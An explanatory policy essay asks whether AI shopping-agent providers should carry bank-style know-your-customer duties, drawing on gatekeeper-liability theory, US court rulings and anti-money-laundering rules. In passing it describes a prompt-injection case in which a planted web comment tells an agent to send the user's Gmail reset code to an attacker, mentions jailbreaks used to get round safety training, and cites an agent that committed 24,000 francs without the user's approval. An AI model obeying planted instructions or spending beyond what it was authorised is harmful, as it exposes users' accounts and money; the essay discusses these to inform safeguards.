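# Should general-purpose AI agents carry know-your-customer duties?

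## Know-your-customer duties and what AI agents do

A know-your-customer (KYC) duty is a legal duty to establish who a customer is and what the business relationship is for, before and while serving them. Banks, the best-known example, owe this duty under anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, which require them and some other businesses to identify, monitor and report their customers.

An AI agent is a general-purpose AI model that acts for a user through a browser, computer or payment tool, rather than only answering in text. The company that runs it, the agent provider, is a new kind of company between shoppers and shops. Someone with a stolen card can give an agent the same task as an honest customer. The fraud then passes through the provider's service, which puts the provider in something like a bank's position. Whether it should also have a bank's duties depends a good deal on what agents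 do in a purchase and how much of it the provider can see.

### How an agent buys something

In June 2026, Visa connected its payment network to ChatGPT. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, described a typical errand in which a customer tells ChatGPT that they want wireless headphones for under $150, and the chatbot finds and buys a pair (Ortutay and Sweet, 2026, *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*).

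To carry out the errand, the agent has to use websites built for people. One method is to imitate a human visitor. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, which covers a product the company has since replaced with ChatGPT Work, describes software that took screenshots of a browser window, worked out what was on the page, then clicked buttons and filled in forms. When a site required a login, the agent paused and captured no screenshots while the user controlled the browser. Another method is to skip the visual page and use direct commands. Shopify, whose software many online shops run on, offers agents commands for searching the catalogue, changing the cart and going to checkout within the shopper's live session. In September 2026 the company extended these commands into the checkout itself. A browser agent can now place the order once the buyer confirms it, according to Southern (2026) in *Shopify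 Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents*.

Newer products let the agent pay without giving the model access to the user's card. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for its user, but Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) states that it cannot see passwords or payment methods. It pays through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. More than a million businesses accept Link, and Stripe says that Muse pays them with the user's saved payment method. For other shops, Link issues a single-use virtual card that works only for the approved purchase.

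OpenAI followed in November with a wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, that lets agents pay without access to the card details (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that the wallet relies on payment tokens, which stand in for the card number, and on a Face ID check for each purchase. At launch, only ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States could use it, a small part of the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week.

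How much the user has to confirm varies by product. Muse users approve the total in the chat. Anthropic's browser extension, Claude in Chrome, has three settings, ranging from approval of each action to no approval and no automatic check. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists actions the agent may not take under any setting, including making purchases, creating accounts and handling sensitive card data. However, the company's product page, *Claude in Chrome*, lists purchases among the actions that require the user's approval.

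Users may also stop confirming purchases as they get used to agents. Visa expects people to approve most purchases at first, but Forestell imagined an agent asking, "Do you want me to just not check?" after a user has approved a thousand of them.

### The five parts of the duty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard for anti-money-laundering (AML) rules. The term "customer" is broad in this standard. Guidelines from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) apply it to anyone who opens a relationship with a bank or makes even a one-off transaction there.

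According to the Commonwealth's guidance on money laundering, a bank must first satisfy itself that customers are who they claim to be. It must then find out what business they expect to do, because it cannot judge whether a transaction is suspicious without knowing the customer's normal activity. FATF's *Recommendation 10*, as reproduced by its Caribbean sister body CFATF, adds that the bank should continue this scrutiny throughout the relationship and match its extent to the risk. Other recommendations in FATF (2012) cover record keeping, reports of suspicious transactions, and "tipping off", which means letting the customer know about a report.

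Five separate parts come out of this, and a legislator could impose some of them on agent providers without the others.

| Part | What a bank does | What it would mean for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Checks the name against reliable documents or data, and finds out who stands behind a company | Establishing which person gives the instructions |
| Understand the purpose | Learns what the account is for and what activity to expect | Establishing what the user wants the purchase for, where that matters |
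| Monitor | Compares transactions with what it knows of the customer | Watching for signs of fraud within a task and across tasks |
| Refuse | Turns away the customer or the transaction | Stopping the task or closing the account |
| Report | Files a confidential report with the authorities | Telling the authorities about the user |

Keeping records supports all five, since a company without records cannot compare today's transaction with last month's or explain a report to an investigator. Agent providers keep records too, but on different terms from banks. OpenAI kept ChatGPT agent's chats and screenshots until the user deleted them, then erased them from its systems within 90 days. Authorised staff could view them to investigate abuse. A record-keeping duty modelled on banking would stop users from choosing when their records are deleted.

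Agent providers differ most from banks in what they can learn about a transaction's purpose. A bank usually sees an amount, a date and a payee, and has to guess the rest. An agent provider receives a written instruction that may include the item, the price limit, the delivery address and sometimes the reason. But a bank can ask a new business customer what turnover to expect and treat a sudden jump as unusual. The provider of a general-purpose agent has no such baseline, because the same user may normally book a flight on Monday, buy printer ink for an office on Tuesday and try to get concert tickets on Friday.

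### Who could carry the duty

When an AI agent makes a purchase, the model, the agent provider, or the shop or bank at the other end of the transaction could do the checking. The model could do it through behaviour that its developer trained into it, such as refusing to use a card that the user admits stealing. The agent provider has accounts, logs, staff and software controls outside the model.

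In Meta's Muse, the provider's controls are separate from the model. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a system called Sentinel that governs the agent's access to the internet. When Muse suggests an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Meta could therefore stop a purchase that its model was ready to make, or allow one that a more cautious model would have declined.

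Shops can block agents outright. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's site from Muse and then blocked the agent, citing security, privacy and transparency. That makes Amazon a gatekeeper, a third party who can prevent a wrong by withholding a service the wrongdoer needs. Its motives were probably mixed, since Bishop places the dispute in a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. Banks and card networks are meanwhile working on "know your agent" (KYA) checks, which establish which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority. *'Know your agent'* (Gordon, 2026) quotes Zhuoqun Bian of Ant Digital Technologies, a Chinese financial technology firm, on the questions involved: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?"

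These candidates have access to different information. The model can access the conversation and the web page, usually for one task. The provider can look across tasks and users, so it could notice twenty new accounts giving the same delivery address. A shop sees the order and a bank sees the card and its history, but neither normally sees the instruction given to the agent.

A provider can also choose to limit what it sees. Meta plans a confidential version of Muse in which only the user holds the encryption key to the agent's whole workspace, including conversations, so Meta cannot read it. A monitoring duty on Meta would be hard to reconcile with that product unless the checks ran inside the encrypted workspace.

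The legal duty has to rest on a person or a company, whoever or whatever does the checking. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) compare software agents with human agents, who agree to act on someone else's behalf. The law controls human agents through liability. An agent who spends $150 when the client authorised $100 may owe the extra $50, and worse conduct can bring criminal penalties. Software never agreed to anything and has no money or liberty to lose, so if the duty fell on the model, nobody would be liable for a breach. The model can still do the checking. Banks already use software to screen payments, and the regulator fines the bank when the software misses something.

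Providers have the means to pass such a duty down to the model. Riedl and Desai describe the February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models, which ranks the company's instructions first, developers' second and users' last. They warn that a company could use this ranking to steer shoppers towards sellers that pay it. They propose training agents to be loyal to the user, except where the user's wishes would break the law. That exception easily covers refusing to commit fraud, but it less clearly covers reporting a user on suspicion, since most suspicion falls short of knowing that anyone has broken the law.

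Some users have no agent provider. Riedl and Desai note that a determined wrongdoer with enough hardware and skill can use a personal computer to run a model without safety training. A duty on providers would not reach that person, so any identity checks would fall to the shop and the bank.

### Fraud by the user and fraud against the user

The term "agent fraud" covers two different crimes, one in which a user commits fraud with an agent and one in which someone hijacks the agent and the user is the victim. In OpenAI's help page example of a hijack, a user gives an agent access to their calendar and email and asks it to find a restaurant for a group dinner. The agent reads a web page comment where an attacker has planted instructions to fetch a password reset code from the user's Gmail and send it to a malicious site. Engineers call this prompt injection. Agents can also make mistakes that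 involve no fraud, such as when a shopping bot mentioned by Riedl and Desai paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs.

KYC duties concern fraud by the user, but most of the safeguards that providers advertise were built for other problems. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a help page from before the company launched its wallet, lists what users should check before they confirm: the website and recipient, the item or reservation details, any change in price, and the action that ChatGPT proposes to take. These checks help users make sure that the purchase is the one they want. They don't stop a thief from buying headphones with someone else's card, because the thief wants that purchase and will approve it. A Face ID check shows that the person holding the phone is the one who set it up, but not that they are entitled to use the card.

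Hiding the card number from the model also protects the cardholder against a hijacked agent but does little about a dishonest user. The wallet could still help against user fraud if the issuing bank verifies the cardholder when somebody adds the card. Providers also have some measures aimed at users. OpenAI listed "refusal patterns for disallowed tasks" among the safeguards of ChatGPT agent, next to its defences against prompt injection.

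### Two running examples

In the card example, the name on the card differs from the name on the user's account. The user might be a student buying a laptop using a parent's card with permission, an office assistant ordering toner on a card in the employer's name, or someone who bought the card number from a thief. The wording of the instruction and the mismatch of names can be identical in all three cases.

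Whether the agent can notice the mismatch depends on the product. Muse never sees the card, so only Link or the bank could compare the names. Under its permissions guide, Claude in Chrome would decline to handle the card or make the purchase, whether the user was the student or the thief. The older ChatGPT agent took no screenshots while a user took over the browser to type in the card number.

In the ticket example, the user wants as many concert tickets, or pairs of limited-edition trainers, as the shop will sell, bought through several accounts. The user may be buying concert tickets for their family of six through each adult's own account, or may be a reseller who runs the accounts under borrowed or invented names to get round the limit per customer. Resale for profit is lawful in many places, and whether evading the limit is an offence depends on the goods and the country. Riedl and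 Desai describe a similar practice in restaurants, where bots book tables and sell the reservations. Diners pay more, and the restaurant bears the loss when nobody turns up.

Ordinary conveniences help the family and the reseller equally. For example, Meta is adding support for the password manager 1Password so that Muse can use a person's existing logins. Claude in Chrome's ban on creating accounts would not stop a reseller who already has accounts. Unlike in the card example, the agent provider has the useful information, because it holds the one instruction that connects several modest orders that appear to the shop to come from separate customers.

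## Why the law makes third parties police their customers

The law normally punishes the person who commits a wrong and leaves alone those who sold them ordinary goods and services. A shop that sells ladders has no duty to ask whether the buyer is a burglar. Similarly, having the information to stop a fraud does not oblige anyone to stop it. Banks are an exception, and anyone who wants to extend that exception to agent providers has to explain why those providers are more like banks than ordinary sellers.

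### Kraakman's four conditions

Most legal writing on this question goes back to the American scholar Reinier Kraakman. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), he asked when the law should hold gatekeepers liable, meaning people who neither commit misconduct nor chiefly profit from it, but who might be able to prevent it. For example, an accountant who refuses to sign false accounts can stop a company from using them to sell shares. Gatekeeper liability supplements the penalties on the wrongdoer by turning business associates into "de facto cops on the beat", with the practical problems and costs of any other policing.

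Kraakman set four conditions for it:

1. The misconduct is serious, and the penalties that the state can realistically impose on wrongdoers do not deter it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop it.
3. Gatekeepers can stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer could go.
4. The law can induce gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

*Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse* (Hu, 2021) treats all four as prerequisites. The argument for duties on agent providers therefore depends on each of them, and the failure of any one weakens it.

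### Do agent providers meet the conditions?

Card fraud fits the deterrence condition well. Most of the reasons Hu gives for why penalties fail against people who misuse personal data also apply to people who misuse card numbers. They hide their identity, may live in a country that will not extradite them, and often have few assets to pay damages. Prosecutors also lack the time to pursue everyone they could charge.

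The ticket example fits less well because, where evading a shop's purchase limit is not an offence, there is no serious misconduct to deter, and a legal duty would make agent providers enforce the shop's commercial terms. Even for card fraud, a milder remedy might be enough. If offenders escape because nobody can trace them, the law could require providers to keep records and give them to investigators on a court order, without requiring them to judge anyone. But those records would be much less useful if the user had signed up under a false name, so this remedy may also need an identity check.

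An agent provider seems at first to have little incentive to police its customers. When a purchase goes wrong, the bank can often reverse it through a chargeback, as Riedl and Desai point out. The bank or the shop then bears the loss, while the agent provider keeps its subscription fee. The internet provider Cox Communications illustrates what can happen when a company earns money from customers who harm others. Record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices of music piracy by its subscribers in about two years. According to the record companies' brief, described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), Cox cut off 32 subscribers for piracy in that time and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the piracy identified.

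The objection is that agent providers have commercial reasons to behave. Amazon's block on Muse showed that a shop can shut out an agent it distrusts, and a provider whose agent became known for fraud would presumably meet more such blocks. Riedl and Desai also give examples of voluntary policing. eBay spent almost $20 million a year on trust and safety, including work against counterfeit goods, although no law required it to help brands in this way. But this work later helped eBay win a lawsuit brought by the jeweller Tiffany, so the example supports threatening companies with liability at least as much as it supports leaving them alone.

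Reliable prevention is the hardest condition to meet. If one provider turns a fraudster away, they can try a laxer one, as Hu also expects. They can attempt a jailbreak, which means wording a request so that the model ignores its safety training. They can download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run without a provider. They may not need AI at all, since ordinary scripts can do card testing, in which a thief makes small purchases with many stolen card numbers to find out which still work.

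Defenders of the duty can reply that each of these routes takes money or effort. Running a model at home requires hardware and skill, and Riedl and Desai note that jailbreaking has become harder. A refusal stops anyone who expects the fraud to be not worth the money and effort of using the next-best tool. Someone who has found one card number and wants a laptop may give up, while a gang with ten thousand numbers will set up its own software.

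A related reply draws on what Riedl and Desai call the "bad tool problem", the concern that agents will let bad actors carry out their plans faster and on a larger scale. If agents also lower the skill needed for fraud, people who could not have written a script will be able to commit it. These people depend most on ready-made agents, so refusing them service would remove much of the new danger.

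Both replies are plausible, but Riedl and Desai argue for them without measuring how many offenders give up and how many switch. The replies also become weaker as open-weight models become easier to install. At best they justify a duty that deters amateurs, which falls short of Kraakman's requirement of reliable prevention. Banks don't fully meet that requirement either, since criminals can use cash.

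Another objection is that banks and shops already screen the same payment. Online sellers ask for a card or other account, and the bank behind it either declines the purchase or takes on the risk. Tuch's *Multiple Gatekeepers* describes the lawyers, investment bankers and accountants on a single deal as an interlocking web of protection. Another gatekeeper helps only if it can notice something the others miss. In the card example the provider usually can't, but in the ticket example only the provider has the instruction that connects the orders. This favours a duty to act on what the provider alone knows over a duty to repeat the bank's checks.

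Whether a gatekeeper can detect misconduct at a reasonable cost depends on how much of each deal it sees. A lawyer working on a share sale may read the company's documents for weeks and question its directors. A general-purpose agent encounters a far wider range of conduct but sees much less of each transaction. A user may ask it to order a laptop for delivery to a certain address by Friday, but the instruction rarely shows whether the user's mother agreed to lend her card.

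The agent provider still knows more than an internet provider such as Cox. Cox knew which account an internet address belonged to, but could not tell which person in a household or coffee shop had copied the music, and could not directly control what they did. An agent provider receives the instruction, runs the software that carries it out, and can pause to ask the customer a question. Asking takes little effort, although a thief can lie in reply.

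### What liability does to honest customers

Even when a gatekeeper meets all four conditions, liability that is too broad may do more harm than good. Hamdani (2003) wrote *Gatekeeper Liability* after Enron collapsed, when many people wanted accountants, underwriters and lawyers to answer for their clients' frauds. He argued that gatekeepers would raise their prices to cover the risk, and that this could drive away only the law-abiding clients.

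Suppose an agent has 1,000 users, ten of whom each cause $500 of fraud losses. Under strict liability, the provider owes the full $5,000 however careful it was, so it adds $5 to every user's bill. Some honest users leave because the agent was worth only a little more to them than its old price. The ten fraudsters stay because $5 is far less than what they steal. If 600 honest users leave, the same $5,000 is split among 400 people and the surcharge rises to $12.50, which may drive out more honest users.

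The price rises because the provider cannot tell honest users from fraudsters. Hamdani recognised that liability also gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor clients and stop misconduct, so the result depends on how well monitoring works. If the provider can find eight of the ten fraudsters for less than they would have cost it, honest users may pay less than they would without monitoring.

A KYC duty can require reasonable checks and penalise a company for skipping them, without making it strictly liable for every fraud that gets through. Honest users then pay for the checks but not for all the fraud. This reduces the problem that Hamdani identified but creates another, because the company then aims to prove that it did the checks. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, counts this among the known flaws of the approach, since gatekeepers may care more about escaping liability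 than about preventing wrongdoing. A provider may find it safest to refuse any user who looks hard to check.

Tuch also warns that gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to watch. This problem is probably milder for agent providers than it was for Enron's accountants, because a company with millions of subscribers can afford to lose one, while an accounting firm may hesitate to lose a client the size of Enron. Agent providers instead face pressure from their customers as a whole, who would rather not answer questions.

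### Supporters and sceptics

Supporters of liability for AI companies hope it will lead to an industry-wide "race to the top" in safety and security, according to Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *How Should AI Liability Work*, which grants that they have a point. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, regard online platforms as central to the harm that bad actors do through them. Riedl and Desai think that good industry practice might stave off rigid regulation, but they warn that a court could hold developers liable if their agents conceal whom they work for.

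Sceptics worry about the power such duties give companies. Van Loo, in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes how regulators make large firms inspect and punish the businesses they deal with. He sees a useful tool for agencies short of money, but also a risk of "unaccountable authority" if the rules are badly designed. In the music case, the ACLU's brief in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al., v. Sony Music Entertainment, et al* (2025), which the Center for Democracy and Technology joined, supported Cox, the internet provider. These civil-liberties groups could take a different position on agents, because losing a home internet connection is worse than losing a shopping assistant.

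Courts have sometimes refused to create such duties for the same reason. In *Castaneda v. Olsher* (2007), the victim of a shooting at a mobile-home park argued that the owner should not have rented to suspected gang members. The California Supreme Court declined to impose that duty, because landlords who feared liability would turn away families because of their ethnicity, teenage sons or clothing.

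Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006) takes a position between the two camps. In his account, American courts and legislators were able to curb the worst online harms through intermediaries, with light regulation and some care for innocent users. On that view, the question is how light a rule can be and still work, and several rules are lighter than a KYC duty.

### Liability for knowingly helping

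Under one lighter rule, a provider would be liable only when it knowingly helps a wrongdoer, and it would not have to identify users or look for fraud. The U.S. Supreme Court has read even this kind of liability narrowly.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), plaintiffs sued social media companies over an ISIS attack in Istanbul, saying the companies had let ISIS use their services and done little to stop it. The statute covered anyone who aids and abets terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that the court unanimously read this to require conscious and culpable participation in the attack itself. The justices feared that a looser reading would make ordinary merchants liable for any misuse of their goods. The companies' algorithms had matched ISIS content with users, but the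 court considered this passive assistance because the algorithms treated all content the same way.

An agent that fills in a stolen card number and presses "buy" takes part in the particular fraud, whereas Twitter had only a remote connection with the attack. Transnational Litigation Blog adds that *Taamneh* may matter less for banks, because they know more about their customers than platforms know about their users. An agent provider may know a good deal about its customers too. But the blog also treats banks differently because social media platforms run automatically once built. Agents do too, which helps the provider. If a user types that the card is stolen and no employee reads the message, a court would have to decide whether the company knew.

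*Cox* narrowed the rule further for copyright. A jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion, and an appeals court agreed that Cox was liable because it kept serving subscribers it knew were pirates. In March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, and that knowing some customers will infringe is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial lawful use.

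If courts applied that test to fraud, most agent providers would escape liability, even if banks had sent them thousands of warnings about the same accounts. General-purpose agents have plenty of lawful uses, and no large provider advertises its agent for fraud. In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, a commentary published the day after the ruling, Mann expects lawyers to invoke the decision in disputes over AI that goes wrong.

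But *Cox* interprets copyright law, and fraud has its own rules on helping a wrongdoer. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but wrote that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability", according to Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026). She would have kept liability for aiding and abetting. Loeb & Loeb's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports her argument that the majority's rule would impose no liability on an internet provider that knowingly connects a company whose website hosts only illegal copies.

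Neither decision prevents a legislature from imposing a KYC duty. The *Cox* majority observed that when Congress wants to make one party liable for another's wrong, it ordinarily says so expressly. Congress could also offer providers a safe harbour, as it did for copyright in 1998. That law protects internet companies from some claims if they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. An equivalent for agents might protect providers that close the accounts of repeat fraudsters. But a safe harbour has little appeal to companies that face no liability, and Sotomayor accused the majority of weakening the 1998 law in this way.

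Liability for knowing help also rewards ignorance, because a provider that never looks at its logs cannot know much about what its users are doing. Hu proposes a middle course for individuals who hold other people's data, who would have to take reasonable steps once they know of facts showing that a person requesting the data is highly likely to misuse it. A similar rule for agents would require a provider to act on a user's admission or a bank's warning, but not to search every conversation for suspicious remarks.

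### Reasonable care and the "Reasonable Agent"

Negligence law goes further, because it can hold a company liable for what it should have noticed. The difficulty is to decide what reasonable care means for software that chooses its own steps. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that judges the provider by the controls it built around the agent. The standard has four requirements:

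- **Confirmation:** The agent describes any high-risk action and gets the user's approval first. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, affect third parties or involve significant money.
- **Transparency:** The agent shows its sources and how uncertain it is when a user might rely on its advice.
- **Grounding:** During long tasks, the system checks that the agent is still pursuing what the user asked for.
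- **Logging:** The company keeps tamper-evident records of prompts, actions and approvals.

Yao's main example is a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Under Yao's approach, if the user had not approved the sponsorship and the system had no spending cap or confirmation step, the developer or the company that deployed the system could be liable. A user who knowingly switches off confirmations would bear more of the blame, but could not give the agent unlimited authority over acts with legal consequences. California already bars companies from defending themselves solely by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

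This approach suits agents that exceed their instructions, but it does much less about users who give criminal ones. The thief in the card example will approve every prompt. Under Yao's rules for reading the log, the purchase is a step the user authorised, so the log is evidence that the user is the wrongdoer. None of the four requirements includes an identity check or a report to the authorities. A court could still decide that a provider owes reasonable care to the cardholder too, and should have stopped a user who tried forty cards in an hour.

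Logging is the requirement most useful against fraud and the closest to a bank's duties. Yao would let a court draw conclusions against a company whose logs are missing or selective. That would add legal risk for products such as Meta's planned confidential version of Muse, whose records Meta could not read.

### Agents that obey the law themselves

A different proposal is to build the safeguard into the agent's own behaviour. In a 2025 *Fordham Law Review* article, Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue for "law-following AI". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises the proposal as one in which developers should design agents to reject illegal actions even when those actions would serve the user. O'Keefe had argued for the idea in 2022, as quoted in *A Case for AI Safety via Law* (2023).

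This argument is based on the law of human agents. An employee who commits fraud on the boss's orders is still answerable for it, because agents must obey the law even when they act for someone else. Without that duty, people could profit from crimes that others commit for them and leave the victims with the loss. Victims would lose this protection if software took over the employee's work without a similar constraint.

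Law-following is narrower than a KYC duty because it covers only refusal. The agent would turn down a user who admits that a card is stolen, but nobody would have to check the user's identity or file a report. The proposal is therefore much less intrusive, and it fits Riedl and Desai's view that an agent's loyalty to its user should not extend to breaking the law.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises a difficulty with designing AI to comply with laws written for people. An act may be harmless when a person does it but harmful when AI does it at much greater speed or scale. A law that allows a fan to buy an extra pair of trainers may give no useful guidance on an agent that can buy thousands.

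Many laws also depend on intent, a concept that is hard to apply to software. In the card example, whether the purchase is a crime depends on the cardholder's permission and on what the user knows about it. An agent that refuses only what it knows to be illegal would serve both the student and the thief, while one that refuses whatever might be illegal would turn both away.

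## How banks identify, monitor and report customers

A bank often cannot tell an honest customer from a criminal either. But besides serving customers or turning them away, a bank under US law can let a payment through and send the government a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report about the transaction.

Suspicious activity reports (SARs) are part of a regime that Congress began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) administers it. According to FinCEN (2026), its rules on anti-money-laundering programmes cover eleven kinds of business, including banks, casinos, dealers in precious metals and operators of credit card systems. In 2025 Congress extended the act to issuers of payment stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency. Congress could add agent providers in the same way.

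### Opening the account

Congress added customer identification to the Bank Secrecy Act in 2001, after the September 11 attacks. When a florist opens a business account, the bank takes her name, address, date of birth and an identification number, and checks them against documents or databases. If the shop is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it.

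The bank then builds a risk profile. It asks what the shop sells, how much money will come in, and whether the florist expects to handle cash or pay anyone abroad. She estimates $12,000 a month, nearly all of it by card, and no foreign payments. The bank gives her a low risk rating.

Even a high-risk rating is weak evidence about any one customer. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study by a trade group for large US banks, surveyed 19 member banks with about 2.36 million "high risk" customers in 2017. At the median bank, roughly 6% of these customers were the subject of a suspicious activity report (SAR), and investigators followed up on 0.3%.

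### From alert to report

Monitoring software compares the florist's payments with her profile and with known patterns of crime. In her seventh month, she deposits $9,500 in cash on each of four days, then sends most of the money abroad. Banks must report cash transactions that exceed $10,000 in a day, so the software raises an alert for possible "structuring", or splitting up cash to avoid that report. The alert is a red flag, a listed sign that calls for a closer look but doesn't by itself prove wrongdoing.

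An employee reviews the alert. The florist may have had several large weddings whose families paid in cash, and the foreign payments may have gone to a Dutch tulip grower. The employee can look at invoices or ask her, and closes the alert if her explanation makes sense. Most alerts seem to end this way. In 2017, the 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or about one for every 25 alerts, although several alerts can lead to the same report.

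If her explanation does not make sense, the bank turns to the legal test in the federal rule, which eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* reproduces. The bank must report a transaction, or a group of them, that involves at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any of the following:

- The money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to hide money that does.
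- The customer designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for this customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

Because the law includes the words "reason to suspect", a bank cannot protect itself by not looking, as it could if the law covered only knowing help. The bank also needs the customer's profile to judge whether a transaction is out of character. Without the florist's forecast of $12,000 a month by card, $38,000 in cash might look ordinary.

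The bank has 30 days to file the report after it first detects the suspicious facts. If it has no suspect, it may take another 30 days to identify one. When a crime needs immediate attention, such as ongoing money laundering, the bank must also telephone law enforcement at once. It keeps the report and the supporting documents for five years and gives investigators the documents on request.

The bank and its staff must not tell the florist about the SAR. The rule forbids them to disclose a SAR, or any information that would reveal that one exists, even under subpoena. The facts behind a SAR are not secret, however. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, describes a joint statement from September 2026 in which FinCEN and the bank regulators distinguished those facts from the SAR itself. A bank may ask a customer where the money came from,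 or tell her that it closed her account over suspected fraud, as long as it does not reveal that it filed a SAR.

The law also protects the bank and its employees from liability to anyone for filing the report or for not telling the florist about it. This protection also covers voluntary reports, including those on amounts below $5,000.

The reporting rule leaves the bank to decide whether to close the account. The bank may keep the florist as a customer if it thinks her explanation is probably true.

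These rules would miss much of the fraud an agent might help with. A thief who buys one $1,500 laptop with a stolen card stays below the $5,000 threshold, and the bank that issued the card has verified the cardholder's identity, not the thief's. The rules apply even less well to the ticket reseller, because the money may be legitimate and the shop's purchase limit is not a banking law.

### Matching the checks to the risk

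Banks decide how closely to check each customer using what FATF calls the risk-based approach. Countries and businesses assess where money laundering is most likely, then concentrate their checks there. A pensioner with a savings account may face only simplified checks, while a company with hidden owners and large foreign transfers faces enhanced ones, such as questions about the source of its wealth. For AI agents, this approach would let most people sign up with an email address and require identity checks only for riskier uses, such as spending large sums or running many accounts.

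The European Union's Regulation 2024/1624 will apply the same anti-money-laundering rules directly in every member state from July 2027. Its test for suspicion resembles the American one but has no minimum amount, so a suspicious €50 payment would count. A business must also hold back a suspicious transaction until it has reported it, and may then proceed if the authorities have not told it otherwise within three working days. This pause would be awkward for an agent that normally buys headphones in a minute, because an unexplained delay could alert a thief to the suspicion.

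American regulators are trying to make their own rules more risk-based. On April 7, 2026, FinCEN proposed a major change to the anti-money-laundering programmes that banks must run, summarised in its *Proposed Rule to Fundamentally Reform Financial Institution AML/CFT Programs* (2026). Banks would put more resources into higher-risk customers and fewer into the rest. If a bank had designed its programme properly, FinCEN would generally penalise it only for a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out. When deciding on a penalty, FinCEN's director would also consider whether the bank used innovative tools such as AI effectively.

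This reform was still unfinished in late 2026. *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, by the law firm Paul Weiss, notes that FinCEN never finalised its 2024 version and that the new one would take effect 12 months after a final rule is issued. The Federal Reserve published a matching proposal in July. In late October, *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) still described the overhaul as a proposal and reported a debate over whether supervision would become smarter or weaker.

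In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the department might raise the dollar thresholds for reports and consider how long a bank had known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). On November 17, FinCEN proposed new rules on customer due diligence, the checks on who customers are and what they do. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) reports that the rules would write into regulation an exemption FinCEN had already granted, so that banks need not identify a company's beneficial owners again each time it opens another account.

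In August 2026, FinCEN did finalize one rule that leaves the government with less information. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule made permanent a March 2025 exemption under which companies formed in the United States don't have to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN.

### Does the regime work?

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in that year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. The ten largest filers submitted about 48% of SARs in fiscal 2023, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024).

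Critics of the regime often cite the Bank Policy Institute's survey, in which a median of 4% of suspicious activity reports (SARs) led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. This figure comes only from banks that record such inquiries. It also leaves out investigators who read a report in FinCEN's database and never contact the bank, so the share of SARs that investigators use is probably higher. The institute represents banks that want lighter rules, but no public body has produced a better figure for the share of reports that are useful.

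A survey of investigators gives a much more favourable picture. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies. Its *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) found that more than 72% had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. These include reports of large cash transactions as well as SARs. American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says* adds that 59% had used Bank Secrecy Act reports to start or assist new investigations.

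Both sets of figures can be right, because an investigator who finds ten useful reports in a year counts as a user even if thousands of other reports were useless. The GAO's survey shows that the database helps investigators, while the bank survey suggests that most individual reports add little.

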